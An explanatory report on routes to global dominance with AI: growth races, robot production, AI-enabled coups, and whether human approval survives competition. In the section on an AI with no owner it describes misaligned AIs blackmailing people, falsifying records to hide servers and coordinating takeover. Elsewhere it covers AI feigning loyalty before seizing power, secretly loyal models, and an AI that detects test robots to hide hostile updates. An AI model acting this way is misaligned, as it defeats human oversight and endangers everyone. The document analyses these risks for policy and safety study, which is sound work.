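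Still, the number of people an AI has to persuade matters as much as how persuasive it is. In the same experiment, 48% of people who opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. Even if officials were just as easy to convince, which is unrealistic, a plan that required five of them to agree independently would succeed only about 2.5% of the time (0.48^5), and those who refused could report the attempt.

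Persuasion is much more likely to succeed if the AI needs only one of several people to agree. Suppose 20 people can each grant the AI what it wants, and each has only a 5% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If two people must both agree, and the AI can approach ten separate pairs, the chance that at least one pair agrees is about 2.5%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they won't if they all ask the same AI for advice or if one of them is another's boss.

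## Can a country outgrow its rivals with AI under human direction?

A country could dominate the world without first attacking or persuading anyone if its economy grew much faster than all others for long enough. AI and robots might make such growth possible, and people could still make the main decisions about what to build and whom to trade with. The machines would have to do routine work without human approval. Whether the lead would last is less certain, because rivals could buy or copy the leader's technology.

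### How a lead could widen

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) tentatively argues that one could. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same.

A shortage of workers helps keep growth at this pace, because a country can build more factories but can't manufacture people to run them. Once AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to make more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson expects this loop to make growth superexponential, which means that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. He models it with a simple equation:

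Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets the speed. Under the equation, a country's growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is its current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, don't trade or share technology, and have a k of 1/3000 per year.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate | Leader's share |
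|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 60% |
| 20 | 100 | 55 | 3.3% | 1.8% | 65% |
| 40 | 300 | 86 | 10% | 2.9% | 78% |
| 45 | 600 | 100 | 20% | 3.3% | 86% |
| 49 | 3,000 | 115 | 100% | 3.8% | 96% |

The rival's output almost triples, but its share of the total still falls to 4%. In year 50 the leader's output would become infinite, so the equation must stop describing a real economy before then. The time scale is only illustrative. If k were ten times as large, the same changes would take five years instead of fifty.

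A narrow lead is much less useful than it looks in the table. Starting from a 60–40 split of total output, the leader has to grow 16-fold to reach 90%. Starting from 51–49, it has to grow almost 200-fold and might run into physical limits first.

Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many growth models do predict 20% a year or more if machines can perform every task. Binder (2026) complains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that economists mostly avoid the question by assuming AI won't become that capable. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost.

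### Getting past half of the world economy

Countries trade, so Davidson's equation applies to trading blocs rather than individual countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained the same technology at once and the rest of the world traded freely among themselves, those countries would outgrow the United States. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

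Davidson thinks AI could take one country past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but the estimate works if the ratio of American to foreign output does, going from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, but a bloc has to keep its members in agreement.

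No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what those suppliers know. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that began with 60% of total output would still have 60%, and after a few years of very fast growth the lost output might look small. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

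But the losses might not be equal. If the leader lost two-thirds of its output and the rest of the world lost only one-third, the leader's share would drop from 60% to 43%, and it would no longer be on course to win. The United States looks vulnerable to a larger loss than its rivals. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China.

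Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Members who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. He doubts that this fear would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

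### Could rivals copy fast enough?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection, because other countries can copy technology that the leader has to invent. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. Copying can also happen quickly in AI. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

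To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most valuable when combined with them. Davidson gives the example of an American AI that tells German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Germany would then have the robots and much of the knowledge needed to make more. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips so that its members can outgrow authoritarian countries.

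Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that people spy, publish and take products apart at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, its rivals would still need months or years to study each new product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. A six-month lead at that pace would be like a 50-year lead today. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo agreed that it would if both sides had similar AI, but he was imagining a leader whose rivals didn't.

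Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly industry can grow before rivals obtain comparable AI. If output doubles every T months, a head start of L months multiplies it by 2^(L/T). A six-month head start thus multiplies output by 64 if it doubles every month, but by only 1.4 if it doubles every year. In AISI's cyber tests, the best downloadable models trail the leaders by four to six months, so a lead of that length would matter only if industry grew extremely fast.

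Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the United States quadrupled its output while other countries' output stayed the same, its share would rise from 25% to 57%. But the first doublings would be slower, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double. If output grew at that rate, a two-year head start would raise the American share only to 32%.

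Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks once AI has replaced the people who know the secrets. This would help the leader but weaken human control, because people can't properly review a technology they don't understand. A government could keep a small group of informed reviewers and accept some risk of spying.

### From a large economy to lasting domination

A rival with 4% of world output could still have nuclear weapons. Fearon's argument that a wealthy country couldn't safely invade a nuclear peer applies too, so the leader would eventually have to turn its new industry into weapons or defences that could overcome retaliation. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. They would have years to consider using force, since the leader couldn't hide an economy that was doubling every year.

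The leader's advantage might also be temporary. Growth should slow when technology approaches its limits, and its rivals could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a country might prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected the rest would have far more energy than those that stayed on Earth.

If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, a country with 90% of world output would get 90% of the solar system and could keep its lead permanently. Davidson isn't sure whether a country with 60% could take nearly everything by arriving first. People could approve each expedition before launch, but they couldn't steer it closely afterwards. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so machines working near the Sun would wait more than 15 minutes for a reply from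 Earth.

### What people could approve as production speeds up

In 2025, Davidson and Rose Hadshar described an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots make physical production grow faster and faster. Davidson and MacAskill discuss its three stages in *When will AI transform the physical world?* At first, AI directs human workers. Then robots and factories make more robots and factories without human labour. Finally, production moves to the atomic scale, as in Drexler's nanotechnology, and becomes faster still.

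The AI needs the least independence while people still do the physical work. It can propose a better factory layout or a new machine, and managers who understand the plan can decide whether to use it. They should usually have time to decide, since production can't move faster than the workers.

Binder has estimated how fast the economy could grow in the robot stage. He used 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others and what equipment it owned. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such a system can sustain. In a simplified version with one product, machines worth $1 produce new machines worth $y each year after paying for materials and wear, and their owners reinvest a fraction s of this output. Output then grows at a rate of sy per year and doubles every ln 2/(sy) years.

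Binder assumes that robots can do all the work but that nobody invents any new technology. His full calculation gives a doubling time of roughly a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. If people kept half the output for themselves, the doubling time would be 20 months. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

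Yearly doubling would be extraordinarily fast, but still exponential rather than superexponential. With fixed technology, the doubling time stays the same, so two fully automated economies would keep their relative sizes. Binder's figures show how a head start could become a large lead. For the lead to keep widening, as Davidson describes, larger economies must also improve their methods faster than smaller ones.

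People can keep approving investments during this stage because there are few large ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 times the factory space of Tesla's Texas plant. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. A two-week official review of each factory would add only about 5% to a nine-month project.

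In reply to critics who say that machines can't do everything, Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because people freed from other jobs can do that task. The same reasoning applies to human approval of AI decisions. If review took one hour in every 1,000 hours of work, output could grow about 1,000-fold, or ten doublings, before the country ran out of reviewers, provided that enough people could learn to do the job well.

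At the atomic scale, delay would matter more than the number of reviewers. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times of about a week. If officials took two weeks to review each new generation of machines, the doubling time would rise from one week to three. They could approve ten doublings at once, but a fault found at the end would already be in about 1,000 times as many machines. Leaders in a close race might stop asking people for approval at this stage.

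### The robots of 2026

Robots are still far from running an economy. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025. It forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, or about 7% growth a year.

Humanoid robot shipments are growing faster, from a tiny base. The lowest of three counts for the first half of 2026 is more than 22,000 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains*). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, an increase of 432% (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The counts may differ partly because organisations disagree about which machines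 to include.

Few of these robots can replace a worker yet. The federation puts 2025 sales of full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use at about 7,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The article adds that most current applications are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. Many buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Carmakers were testing only a handful or a few dozen in each plant.

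ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports that the average price of humanoids sold by the Chinese company Unitree fell 72%, from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan (about $25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025. The average cost of making one fell only 15%, to 62,200 yuan, so much of the price drop must have come from lower profit margins, perhaps because Unitree was selling more of its cheaper models. Its R1 now starts at 26,900 yuan (about $4,000).

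These prices are low enough for Binder's argument if the robots become good workers. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace labour costing $30 an hour and pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that worked 12 hours a day at a quarter of a person's speed would take about 11 months, not counting electricity and repairs. Even that would be a good investment, so the main obstacle is the robots' limited abilities.

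Even if humanoid robots suddenly became capable, factories would need time to make them. Denain and Rivière find that the scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supplies would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable reducer went into them. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could certainly make 1.5 million to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million.

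Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run this expansion. People managed very fast growth during the Second World War, when American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and production of synthetic rubber more than fourfold. A whole economy is harder to expand than one product, but these examples suggest that human management wouldn't by itself rule out yearly doubling.

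Drexler's *Toward deep automation*, published in AI Prospects, criticises the idea that humanoid robots will simply take workers' places in factories. Binder expects mostly specialised machines, such as robotic arms and self-driving excavators. Readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* disagreed about whether chips would hold back growth. One thought chip production might limit it after the fourth doubling, if not the first.

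China looks better placed than the United States to build the robots. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about nine times as many as the United States. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to build AGI but win the industrial one.

### Rationing robots and computing

Governments could also decide how many robots to allow. *AI 2040*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its "Plan A", countries would confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and limit the growth of robot and computer production to fourfold a year. Companies would need permits for both.

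According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the plan, the United States would be limited in 2032 to 80 million robots and computing equal to 5 billion H100s, a widely used AI chip. A permit for one robot would cost around $200,000, several times as much as the robot. If the government sold all 80 million permits at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American. In the scenario, each citizen receives a dividend of $45,000 that year.

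Even with these limits, the economy would grow very fast. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* puts the scenario's growth at 50% in 2032, and the reviewer says American growth passes 80% in 2033. The reviewer would expect growth of 30% to 60% a year under limits probably weaker than the plan's.

A permit system would give people a real veto without requiring them to watch each robot. It could also stop one country from outgrowing another, because if every country's limit rose fourfold each year, their shares would stay the same. The starting limits would therefore matter a great deal, and the reviewer expects them to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Limits based on the robots each country already has would preserve China's lead, while limits based on population would reduce it. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

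*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's charge that under Plan A an elite would cap robots and computing, creating artificial scarcity for governments to profit from. The response denies that the deal would create a central planner. Davidson worries that countries would keep accumulating computers under the deal. He estimates that if the deal broke down in 2033, AI progress could be 25 times faster than without the stockpile. One reader replied in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that some experiments take a fixed time however many computers are available.

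### Many independent machines, few large decisions

Outgrowing the world requires deploying AI more widely than any other route does. AI would have to work in mines, power stations, factories and transport, probably in several countries, whereas a cyberattack might begin with one group's computers. AI would also direct more resources than on any other route, because software would run the equipment even if people owned all of it.

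Individual robots need independence only for routine choices. If each of 80 million robots made one choice a minute, they would make about 115 billion choices a day, too many for people to approve one by one. But a robot could decide how to grip a pipe while people decide where the pipeline goes. On the four-level scale, the robots would act alone from moment to moment, but their actions over a day or week would be subject to later review. AI could stay at the advice level for decisions about investment, trade and the use of new weapons.

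Limiting AI to advice throughout the economy would be much more expensive. A RAND model compares a world with autonomous AI agents to one where AI is only a tool. Between 2025 and 2045, the economies with agents grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and end up nearly four times as large as those without. An extra 3.8 points a year would only about double an economy over 20 years, so a few very fast-growing simulations probably account for the rest of the gap. The model assumes that developers have solved the safety problems of agents.

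Letting robots do routine tasks independently could become more dangerous if they all ran the same software. A second RAND paper warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. A government could require people to approve each update and test it on a few thousand robots before the rest received it. Even for a fleet of 80 million, the number of decisions would be manageable. But if an AI wrote the update and could recognise when it was running on a test robot, the trial might not reveal any hostile behaviour.

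## Which actors could win without letting the AI act alone?

A state has the best chance of winning while its AI mostly gives advice, because it already has soldiers, factories and the legal authority to use them. A company or small group would need AI to replace people it doesn't command, and an AI with aims of its own would have to act alone from the start. Rivalry could still push a state to stop requiring human approval for its AI's actions, especially if its lead were only a few months.

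### What a state already has

Even a perfect design is useful only to someone who can build it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a superintelligence designed a missile defence, how fast a country could build it might still depend on the industry it already had. The armed forces also have to adopt what engineers invent. Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second.

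A state can order work from shipyards, test missiles openly and pay for its mistakes out of taxes, so the AI doesn't need to direct anything itself.

The state may not lose much by working this way. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the right comparison for an AI agent is a person with equally good AI tools, not a person without them. An agent has the advantage in quick, small decisions, because people lose time passing questions to a tool and reading the answers. The delay hardly matters in large decisions. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can get out a calculator for a big financial choice. Much of a weapons programme consists of large, slow decisions, though intercepting missiles and moving through a defended network require quick ones.

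Armed forces are slow for other reasons too. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a podcast interview, they take far longer to test a breakthrough and fit it into their doctrine than scientists take to make it. If testing and adoption take two years, a two-week review by senior officials adds only about 2% to that time. A government would save more time by cutting the tests than by skipping the review, but it might then not find the faults until a nuclear war.

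A state's dependence on people also limits its leaders. Thousands of officials, soldiers and engineers have to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or tell a journalist.

### A leader who no longer needs other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove the need for other people's support in seizing power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but plotters have always had to persuade soldiers to join them or stand aside. Even a dictator relies on an army, a civil service and a workforce. If AI could do all those jobs, a leader could seize power without anyone else's consent.

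Forethought identifies three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty: AI systems openly obey one leader. For example, an army in a crisis might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first.
- Secret loyalty: AI systems appear to serve an institution but really serve someone else. An executive could tell a company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to later ones, including those that the army buys.
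- Exclusive access: a few people have much better AI than everyone else for designing weapons, hacking, planning or persuasion. They could use it even if the army had no AI of its own.

The factors reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker AI.

A robot army that does exactly what a president orders is independent of everyone except the president, because no soldier or official has to agree to the order. This report's four-level scale counts the president's decision as human approval, so an AI-enabled coup could score low on independence and still bypass nearly everyone who might have stopped it.

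In practice the score wouldn't stay low, because one person can't supervise a whole workforce. A leader who approved one decision a minute for 12 hours a day would make 720 approvals a day. Split equally among a million AI workers, that would give each worker one approval about every four years. The leader could set the goals and approve the largest steps, but the AI would have to do nearly everything else alone or with review only afterward.

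Bringing in more people would make supervision easier but secrecy harder. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 90% with ten people and about 5% with 300 (0.99^300). The plotters therefore have a reason to use AI even for work that people could do equally well.

A company could try to build its own force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research and then all its other jobs, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones and attack key officials. The company doesn't have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

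The main weakness of this plan is that it would be hard to keep secret. Forethought argues that building an army is visible today because it takes many people, and that automation would make it easier to hide. But automated factories still need land, electricity and raw materials, so other people could still notice them. The company might do better to disguise military production as ordinary industry and convert the factories late.

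Seizing one country is also far from dominating the world. Forethought suggests that if the country were far ahead in AI, its new rulers could then gain control of all the others. A small group's most realistic route to a decisive advantage may therefore be to capture a state and use its weapons and factories. The group would then have a state's resources but far fewer people able to refuse its orders.

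All three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than the AI of 2025, and loyal AI workers would also have to replace people in governments and armies. The few humanoid robots now in factories can't do that. Forethought recommends preparing anyway by requiring several officials to approve important military orders and by buying military AI from more than one developer.

It also recommends training AI to refuse illegal orders, which would give the AI more independence. Armies currently design their AI systems to follow instructions, and they make the human operator responsible for obeying the law. If a robot replaced the soldier who would have refused to fire on parliament, the robot would need to be able to refuse. Commanders may not trust it to make that judgment, and a leader might use another AI to write a legal justification that persuades the robot to obey.

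### An AI with no owner behind it

A misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve, starts with no army and no legal right to own anything. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that such AIs could still defeat humanity, even if each was only about as able as a skilled person. He assumed that they would want to and that they would cooperate with each other.

Developers use far more computing power to train an AI than to run one copy of it. Karnofsky estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

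The AIs would also need somewhere to run where people couldn't switch them off. Karnofsky suggested that they might recruit or blackmail people to rent property for them, or falsify a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing normal work. He expected people to do much of the rest by putting AI in charge of businesses, vehicles and weapons because it was profitable.

The AIs could start from a much weaker position than the headline number suggests. If they could secretly use only 0.1% of the computing power, they would have several hundred thousand copies. That is more workers than the Manhattan Project had, but they would have no laboratories or factories, and nobody to move anything for them.

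Grace doubts that intelligence by itself brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern American is more powerful because they can use what other people have discovered and built. Differences in intelligence within a society matter much less. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but far from enough to dominate others.

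An AI could read most of what people have written, but its power would also depend on what people let it do. It may have no right to own property or sign contracts, and the money it earns may go to its owner. Employers might prefer a slightly less capable person or tool to an AI they don't trust. Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

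This is a good reply to the fear that one clever machine would quickly outdo everyone, but it works less well against Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs form a society of their own. Grace accepts that AIs with enough combined ability could probably take over, and that they may be better than people at coordinating. The remaining dispute is over whether the copies would get the computers and machines they needed, and whether they would work together. They might not cooperate if different companies had trained them for different purposes. In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no sign that its models were working with other agents, though those models weren't trying to take over anything.

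The table compares the three kinds of holder.

| Holder | What it starts with | What it still needs | Least independence the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Soldiers, factories, legal authority, perhaps nuclear weapons | A way to overcome its rivals' retaliation | Advises on large decisions, acts alone in a few fast tasks |
| Company or small group | Money, computers, perhaps the best AI | Armed force, and probably control of a state | Obeys its leader, but does most of the work under later review or alone |
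| Misaligned AI | Its own abilities | Safe computers, money, helpers, weapons | Acts alone throughout |

### Is a lead long enough for people to decide?

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, but that a disarming strike would take two to five years to prepare. In September 2026, President Trump claimed a longer lead of at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. To prepare the strike in seven months, the leader would have to work 3.4 to 8.6 times faster than Pimpale expects. That would be very hard, because the two-to-five-year estimate already assumes that AI does much of the design work, and experiments limit any further speedup.

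However, the leader doesn't necessarily have to finish before the rival catches up in AI. The rival would then need time to build a defence. If the programme takes T months, the lead is L months, and the rival needs C months after catching up to build an adequate defence, the leader finishes first when

T < L + C

With a two-year programme and a seven-month lead, the programme succeeds only if C, the time a rival needs after catching up to put its fastest effective defence in place, is more than 17 months. Building new submarines would take much longer than that, but sending more existing submarines to sea might take only weeks, if that were enough to protect the rival. A rival that noticed the programme could also start before catching up.

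Human approval adds to T. If the programme includes 12 major decisions and work stops for two weeks while officials study each one, the delay is 24 weeks, or about five and a half months. That would use up most of a seven-month lead but less than a quarter of a two-year one. The delay would be shorter if the engineers could do other work while they waited.

The lead may also grow. Pimpale thinks AI companies are close together today partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, which governments might stop. Better AI can also speed up the research that produces the next AI. If the leader's AI research moves g times as fast as the rival's, then after t months the lead, measured in months of the rival's progress, is

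L + (g − 1)t

A seven-month lead would grow to 31 months after two years if the leader moved twice as fast as its rival. If human review cut the leader's speed to 1.5 times the rival's, the lead would grow to 19 months. Review could therefore set the leader back more in AI research than in weapons development, because it slows the growth of the lead. These figures hold only if the rival doesn't speed up too, and it probably would.

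Hendrycks and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which AI does all AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, the project would do ten years of research in one. Thorough human review would make this safer but would slow the research to human speed. A state might still be tempted to remove people from its AI research, even if it kept them in charge of every missile.

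### When approval becomes a reflex

A state's requirement for human approval can also become a formality. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could present military decisions so quickly that the person supervising it just clicks "accept, accept, accept". Feng and colleagues worried about the same rubber-stamping, which in effect leaves the AI acting alone.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly worries that without clear limits on what machines may decide, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, Liao told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

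Hendrycks and colleagues suggest focusing human attention more on attacks that are severe or could widen the war, and less on approving every small engagement. They fear a "flash war", in which a minor AI error leads to retaliation before anyone can intervene, much as automated selling escalated in the flash crash of 2010. Their suggestion would leave officers more time for the most important decisions. But someone still has to identify those decisions, and an AI that sorts them could misclassify one.

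Leaders might knowingly stop requiring human approval of the AI's actions if they feared defeat enough. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times as high.

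A simple calculation shows how much the fear of defeat matters. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of beating its rival if people approve the AI's decisions, and a 70% chance if they don't. Dropping approval also brings a risk r of losing control of the AI. Count victory as 1, losing control as 0, and defeat by the rival as v. Dropping approval looks worthwhile if

(1 − r)(0.7 + 0.3v) > 0.5 + 0.5v

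Leaders who think defeat is as bad as losing control (v = 0) would accept a risk of up to 29%. The limit falls to 12% if they think defeat is half as good as victory, and to 2% if they think it is 90% as good. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the rest of the world, which would bear the same risk without having agreed to it. But the formula suggests that making defeat less frightening could do as much to preserve human control as making the AI safer.

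### Rivals who would sabotage the leader

A country falling behind might attack the leader's AI programme. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each country knows that if it tries to monopolise power through AI, others will disable its project.

A rival could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage training, then openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, and finally bomb them. Training runs are unpredictable, so engineers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. Building data centres underground would protect them from missiles but could take three to five times as long, and a seven-month lead could disappear during construction. It also wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal staff.

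Keeping people in charge of the AI wouldn't reassure the rival much, because the leader could still use it to dominate its rivals. The leader might also lose control of the AI, which might then threaten everyone. To avoid an attack, the leader would have to show what its project was for, perhaps by accepting inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a data centre and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing its secrets.

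Sabotage might also make human approval harder to maintain. A leader that feared spies would tell fewer people about the project, leaving fewer able to review it, and would have a reason to finish quickly. Pimpale adds in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that sabotage works only if the rival acts before the leader finishes training the AI it needs. Both sides would then be under pressure to act before they were sure what the other was doing.

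It isn't clear that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues call sabotage relatively easy, but the attacker has to know which project is dangerous and how close it is to success. Bombing a data centre could also start the war that the attacker hoped to avoid. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but didn't do it.

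### Owners who let the AI go

People might also give an AI its freedom without being tricked or defeated. Sotala lists five reasons why owners might do so:

- They expect to make money, or fear losing to competitors who have already done it.
- They are criminals or terrorists who want the damage.
- They think keeping the AI confined is morally wrong.
- They are confident that it is safe.
- They are desperate, for example because they are close to death.

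An owner might even put the AI in charge of a large company. The AI would then start with money, staff and legal contracts, which would remove many of the obstacles Grace describes. A state losing a war could be as desperate as a dying owner, and might give control of its defences to an AI it would never have trusted in peacetime.

A release could also happen gradually. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments give AI one job after another until it makes all the decisions. People know this is risky, but they have come to depend on the AI and like what it provides. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such dependence becomes hard to reverse, because people forget how to do the work and switching off the AI would cut off their livelihoods. In an army, each handover might seem sensible because a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

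The risk that someone releases a dangerous AI depends on the number of owners as well as their reasons. If 1,000 organisations each had a 0.1% chance per year of releasing one, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be about 63%. A single national project would create fewer opportunities for release, and several officials would probably have to agree to it. But centralisation also makes access to the AI more exclusive, which makes a coup easier. And an AI released by a minor owner would be less likely to win than one released by the leader, because the defenders would have better AI.

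### What might hold a leader back

Someone who wants to dominate the world has a selfish reason to keep control of the AI, because losing control would mean losing their chance at power and perhaps dying with everyone else. A coup leader has the same reason. Forethought notes that an AI might pretend to be loyal, help the coup succeed and then take power itself. By then, the leader would have dismissed the people who could have helped stop it.

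This fear may grow as AI improves. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November 2026 warning against a "handover" of society to AI. VOA reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Leaders who believe this should be less willing to build such a system, but they might build it anyway if they think a rival is about to.

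Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that in September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. By contrast, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, and to protect soldiers' own skills, but Congress hasn't passed either.

### What the United States and China said

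Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He also said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

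VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The published Chinese account was more general. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

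An earlier and narrower agreement had firmer support. When Xi met President Biden in November 2024, the White House stated in writing that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary included the same point. In September 2026, both governments also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, one of the results of a summit in Washington, according to CBS News. Trump said at the time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

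TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major under the November agreement, how much a person must do to be involved, or how anyone would check. Checking would be especially difficult because a satellite can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer studied a recommendation or just clicked "accept". Each country might suspect the other of cheating and, to keep up, remove its own people from decisions.

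Even if both countries kept the agreement, it would do little to stop either from seeking a decisive advantage. It covers military decisions, so it wouldn't slow the AI research that could extend a lead. A president who ordered a disarming strike on an AI's advice would also be complying with it, because a person would have decided to attack.
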